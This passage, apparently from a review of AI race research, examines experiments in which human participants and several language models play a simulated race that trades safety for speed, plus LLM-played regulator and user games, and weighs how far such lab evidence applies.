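Most of these models assume a single authority whose rules reach every competitor. Jensen and colleagues point out that a country may regulate too little because it wants its own developers to win. Companies may also move to escape strict rules, a possibility that *Trust AI Regulation?* leaves to future work. A sanction that slows developers in one country would then help their rivals elsewhere.

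## Do people and language models behave as the race models predict?

The race models assume that competitors either calculate their best choice or copy whoever earns more. In a 2026 experiment, people who played a simple AI race didn't fit either description well. They were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They tended to cut corners on safety after their rival did, but there is only weak evidence that falling behind made them less careful. Language models in the same race ranged from mostly safe to mostly unsafe, so there is no single pattern of behavior to compare with theory.

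### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each person played a company in a short version of the race from *To regulate or not*.

1. In each round, both players choose at the same time between Safe, which moves a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earns 1.4 points more than Safe in that round, whatever the rival does.
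2. Both then see each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.
3. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.
4. The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Tied players split the prize.
5. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe. The loser faces no such risk.

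The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. The table gives the points a player can expect from two simple strategies, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 55.8% |
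| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 56.4% |

Two players who always choose Safe do better than two who always choose Unsafe once the maximum exceeds about 13%. At maximums of 60% and 90%, participants therefore had a lot to gain from both choosing Safe, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

### The planned tests found nothing

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the hypothesis that people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference (t = −0.01, p = 1 after correction for multiple comparisons). They also expected people who liked risk to choose Unsafe more often. To measure liking for risk, they had participants first pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict behaviour in the race.

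The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing the first results. Its participants chose Unsafe significantly more often than those in the 60% and 90% treatments. However, the treatments ran in different months and drew different groups of people. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed participants in the 10% treatment, 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment. In regressions that account for nationality, sex, age and risk preference, the differences between treatments are no longer significant. People may take more risks when the danger is very low, but this comparison can't establish that they do.

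### Following a rival and falling behind

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants for other patterns. They label this work exploratory. Such searches are more likely to find patterns that arose by chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the results.

The analysis estimates how the odds of choosing Unsafe depend on what happened earlier in the race. A positive coefficient means Unsafe becomes more likely. The estimates vary with the specification, especially those for a player's position.

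| Specification | Rival's last choice was Unsafe | Being one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | +0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Separate effects, with the player's first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | +0.065 (not significant) |
| Interacting effects | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| Interacting effects, with the player's first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
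| Registered model, with differences between pairs | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

The result for the rival's last choice is the stronger one. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. In the last row, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout the race, the estimate falls by more than half and narrowly misses significance. But the researchers matched strangers at random, so if both members of a pair were unusually reckless, that may be partly because they reacted to each other. The model in the last row could therefore understate how much people follow their rivals.

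The result for position is much less secure. It is significant in only one of the five specifications, and its sign changes in specifications without interactions. The significant estimate, −0.296, applies only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. In that case, being a full step behind instead of level would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. In the same specification, the effect reverses for players who had just chosen Unsafe, who were more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

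Selection could explain part of this inconsistency, because people who habitually choose Unsafe move faster and so are more often ahead. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The estimate does become more negative when the analysis includes the player's first choice, which partly captures such habits. Still, the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is stronger than the evidence supports. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

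Together, these factors also explain little of the variation in what people did from round to round. The fullest specification improves on a constant guess by only 4%, as measured by McFadden's pseudo R², a standard measure of fit.

### A model fitted afterwards

Fernández Domingos and Han then built the four-strategy evolutionary model mentioned earlier. They included two strategies that copy the rival, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe, because the regressions suggested that people respond to their rivals and that first choices matter.

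If developers nearly always copy those who earn more, this model predicts a sudden drop in Unsafe choices as the maximum risk rises. In a reconstruction in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), Unsafe makes up 99% of choices at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. Participants' share of Unsafe choices did not drop between 60% and 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han got a much better match by making imitation weak and random experimentation more frequent. They set the chance of trying a random strategy at 5% and found the best fit with β, the influence of payoffs on copying, at 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 55% chance of copying someone who earns 20 points more, compared with near certainty at the original value of 2. If payoffs had no influence, the model would predict 50% Unsafe choices at every risk level, because its strategies are symmetrical.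 That is already close to the observed rates of 56% to 64%, so payoffs have to explain only a small difference in the fitted version.

This kind of fit is weaker evidence than a prediction because the researchers chose both the strategies and the strength of imitation after seeing how people behaved, and they had only three treatments to match. Other models with a lot of randomness might fit equally well. The 10% treatment was closer to a real test because the revised model had predicted a clearer difference at low risk before the researchers collected those data. The difference appeared, but the changes in timing and nationality make it hard to interpret.

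The experiment also couldn't test imitation directly. Each person played a single race and saw only one rival, so nobody could learn which strategies had earned the most in other races and copy them. People who played many races and saw other players' earnings might come closer to the evolutionary prediction.

### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of choices from each model with those of 340 people from the original experiment. Five of the seven models are cheaper, faster variants rather than their developers' most capable systems, although the paper refers to "frontier" models.

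Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54%. Claude Opus 5 (33%), Claude Sonnet 5 (22%) and GPT-5-nano (17%) chose it less often, and the three Gemini models chose it more often (73% to 83%).

The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The following rates for five of them come from only ten races at each risk level.

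| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Since it chose Unsafe 33% of the time overall, it must have been nearly always safe at 60% too. These choices earn two identical players the most at each risk level, among the simple strategies in the earlier table. The evolutionary model instead predicts that unsafe strategies still dominate at 60%. A model may keep choosing Safe more easily against its own copy than against a different rival, but Pham and colleagues did not test this.

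People varied much more than any one model. A clustering program sorted the sequences of choices and positions into eleven common patterns, and people produced all eleven. For GPT-5-nano, 95% of sequences fit just three of the patterns. In a separate analysis with four broad types of human player, 99% of GPT-5-nano's sequences belonged to the cautious type, compared with 39% of people's. GPT-5.4-nano was the only model to produce all four types, but in different proportions from people.

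One language model's choices vary less than those of a human sample, which is a good reason not to use a model in place of people, even if its average looks right. But the comparison is between hundreds of people and one system answering the same prompt repeatedly, which probably accounts for some of the difference. A single person who played 60 races would probably also vary less than a group. The seven models together varied far more than any one of them.

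Instructions could change a model's behaviour more than the risk did. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive at six levels, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the lowest to the highest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk preference made almost no difference. However, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared older language models with 214 national security experts in a US–China crisis game, found no significant difference when the simulated players were described as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

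It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race in only 22% of cases and correctly calculated expected payoffs in 17%. Its rate of unsafe choices also varied from zero to about a third depending on the story around the game, even when the rules and payoffs were the same. The seven newer models may have understood the game much better, but we can't tell from their choices alone.

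### Races with more companies

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using the two small GPT models. In 180 races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano's rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the number of companies grew.

These races are a poor test of whether extra competitors increase danger, because adding companies also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompts. The companies divide a fixed income, so if all play safe, each earns 1 point per round with two companies, 0.33 with three and −0.2 with five. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rate with three companies is well above its 54% in the two-player race, but Pham and colleagues had no matching two-player condition and do not attribute the difference to the extra rival.

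The larger races also show no consistent difference between leaders and laggards. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead and 33% when last. With a risk-taking description, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. The researchers suggest that this reflects selection, which may also affect the human results, because a company that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in front. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

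### Language models as regulators and users

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* adds evidence that the choice of language model can change the conclusion. In its experiments, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, both much older than the models in the race study, play the users, developers and regulators from *Trust AI Regulation?*. In that paper's theory, users can encourage enforcement by refusing systems whose regulator has a poor record.

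In single-round games where users could see the regulator's record, GPT-4o's players tended to adopt AI, develop it safely and enforce the rules, while Mistral's tended to refuse it, develop it unsafely and neglect enforcement. In one version, even an unsafe system had some value to users, so a user could never earn more by always refusing than by trusting only good regulators. Mistral's refusals in that version look more like a reaction to the description of the game than a calculation of self-interest.

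Repetition didn't have a consistent effect either. Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o became less cooperative, while those played by Mistral became less cooperative at first and then recovered. If one government had tested a policy only on GPT-4o and another only on Mistral, they could have drawn opposite conclusions.

### What private risk and small stakes leave out

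In most of the race models, a disaster strikes everyone. In the experiment, a setback affects only the player who wins or ties, so a player who is behind risks nothing by choosing Unsafe unless it catches up. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts safe and then copies an always-unsafe rival stays half a step behind and expects about 17 points, more than the winner's 12. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, by contrast, the laggard can cause a disaster that it suffers itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fear of a shared disaster would restrain a losing country.

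The competitive pressure was also the same in every treatment. No participants developed the technology alone, so the researchers can't separate the effect of having a rival from the attraction of earning 1.4 extra points per round.

We can learn little from a £2 prize about how a government would act if it thought its survival was at stake. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, argue that behaviour also depends on who is watching, the context, and how researchers select the participants and tasks. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, they expect financial motives to matter more as stakes rise, so experiments with small stakes may make people look too altruistic. If participants chose Safe partly out of consideration for their rival, companies competing for billions might be less careful.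 But companies and states would also lose far more in a disaster, which could make them more careful, so we can't apply the results to them directly.

Ordinary people may still be a reasonable substitute for political leaders in some experiments. A review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that only 19 of 162 experimental effects differed significantly between elites and the public. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the broad pattern but found that the groups may look alike mainly because most treatments changed neither. Of the 139 effects they considered relevant, only 28 were significant among the public and 30 among elites. Of those 30, 19 differed from the effect on the public, although selecting significant effects tends to exaggerate such differences.

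Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants explore possible AI futures, can include far more of the politics of an AI race than a choice between two options. But *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) bases its lessons on structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Such interviews can suggest mechanisms that the models omit, but they can't measure how much any one mechanism changes behaviour.

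Simple experiments are better suited to testing individual mechanisms. To test whether falling behind makes people reckless, researchers could register the prediction in advance and give randomly chosen players a head start, so that earlier recklessness doesn't determine who starts ahead. The same experiment could also test whether shared danger makes the player who is behind more careful, if a setback wiped out both players' earnings in some races and only the winner's in others.
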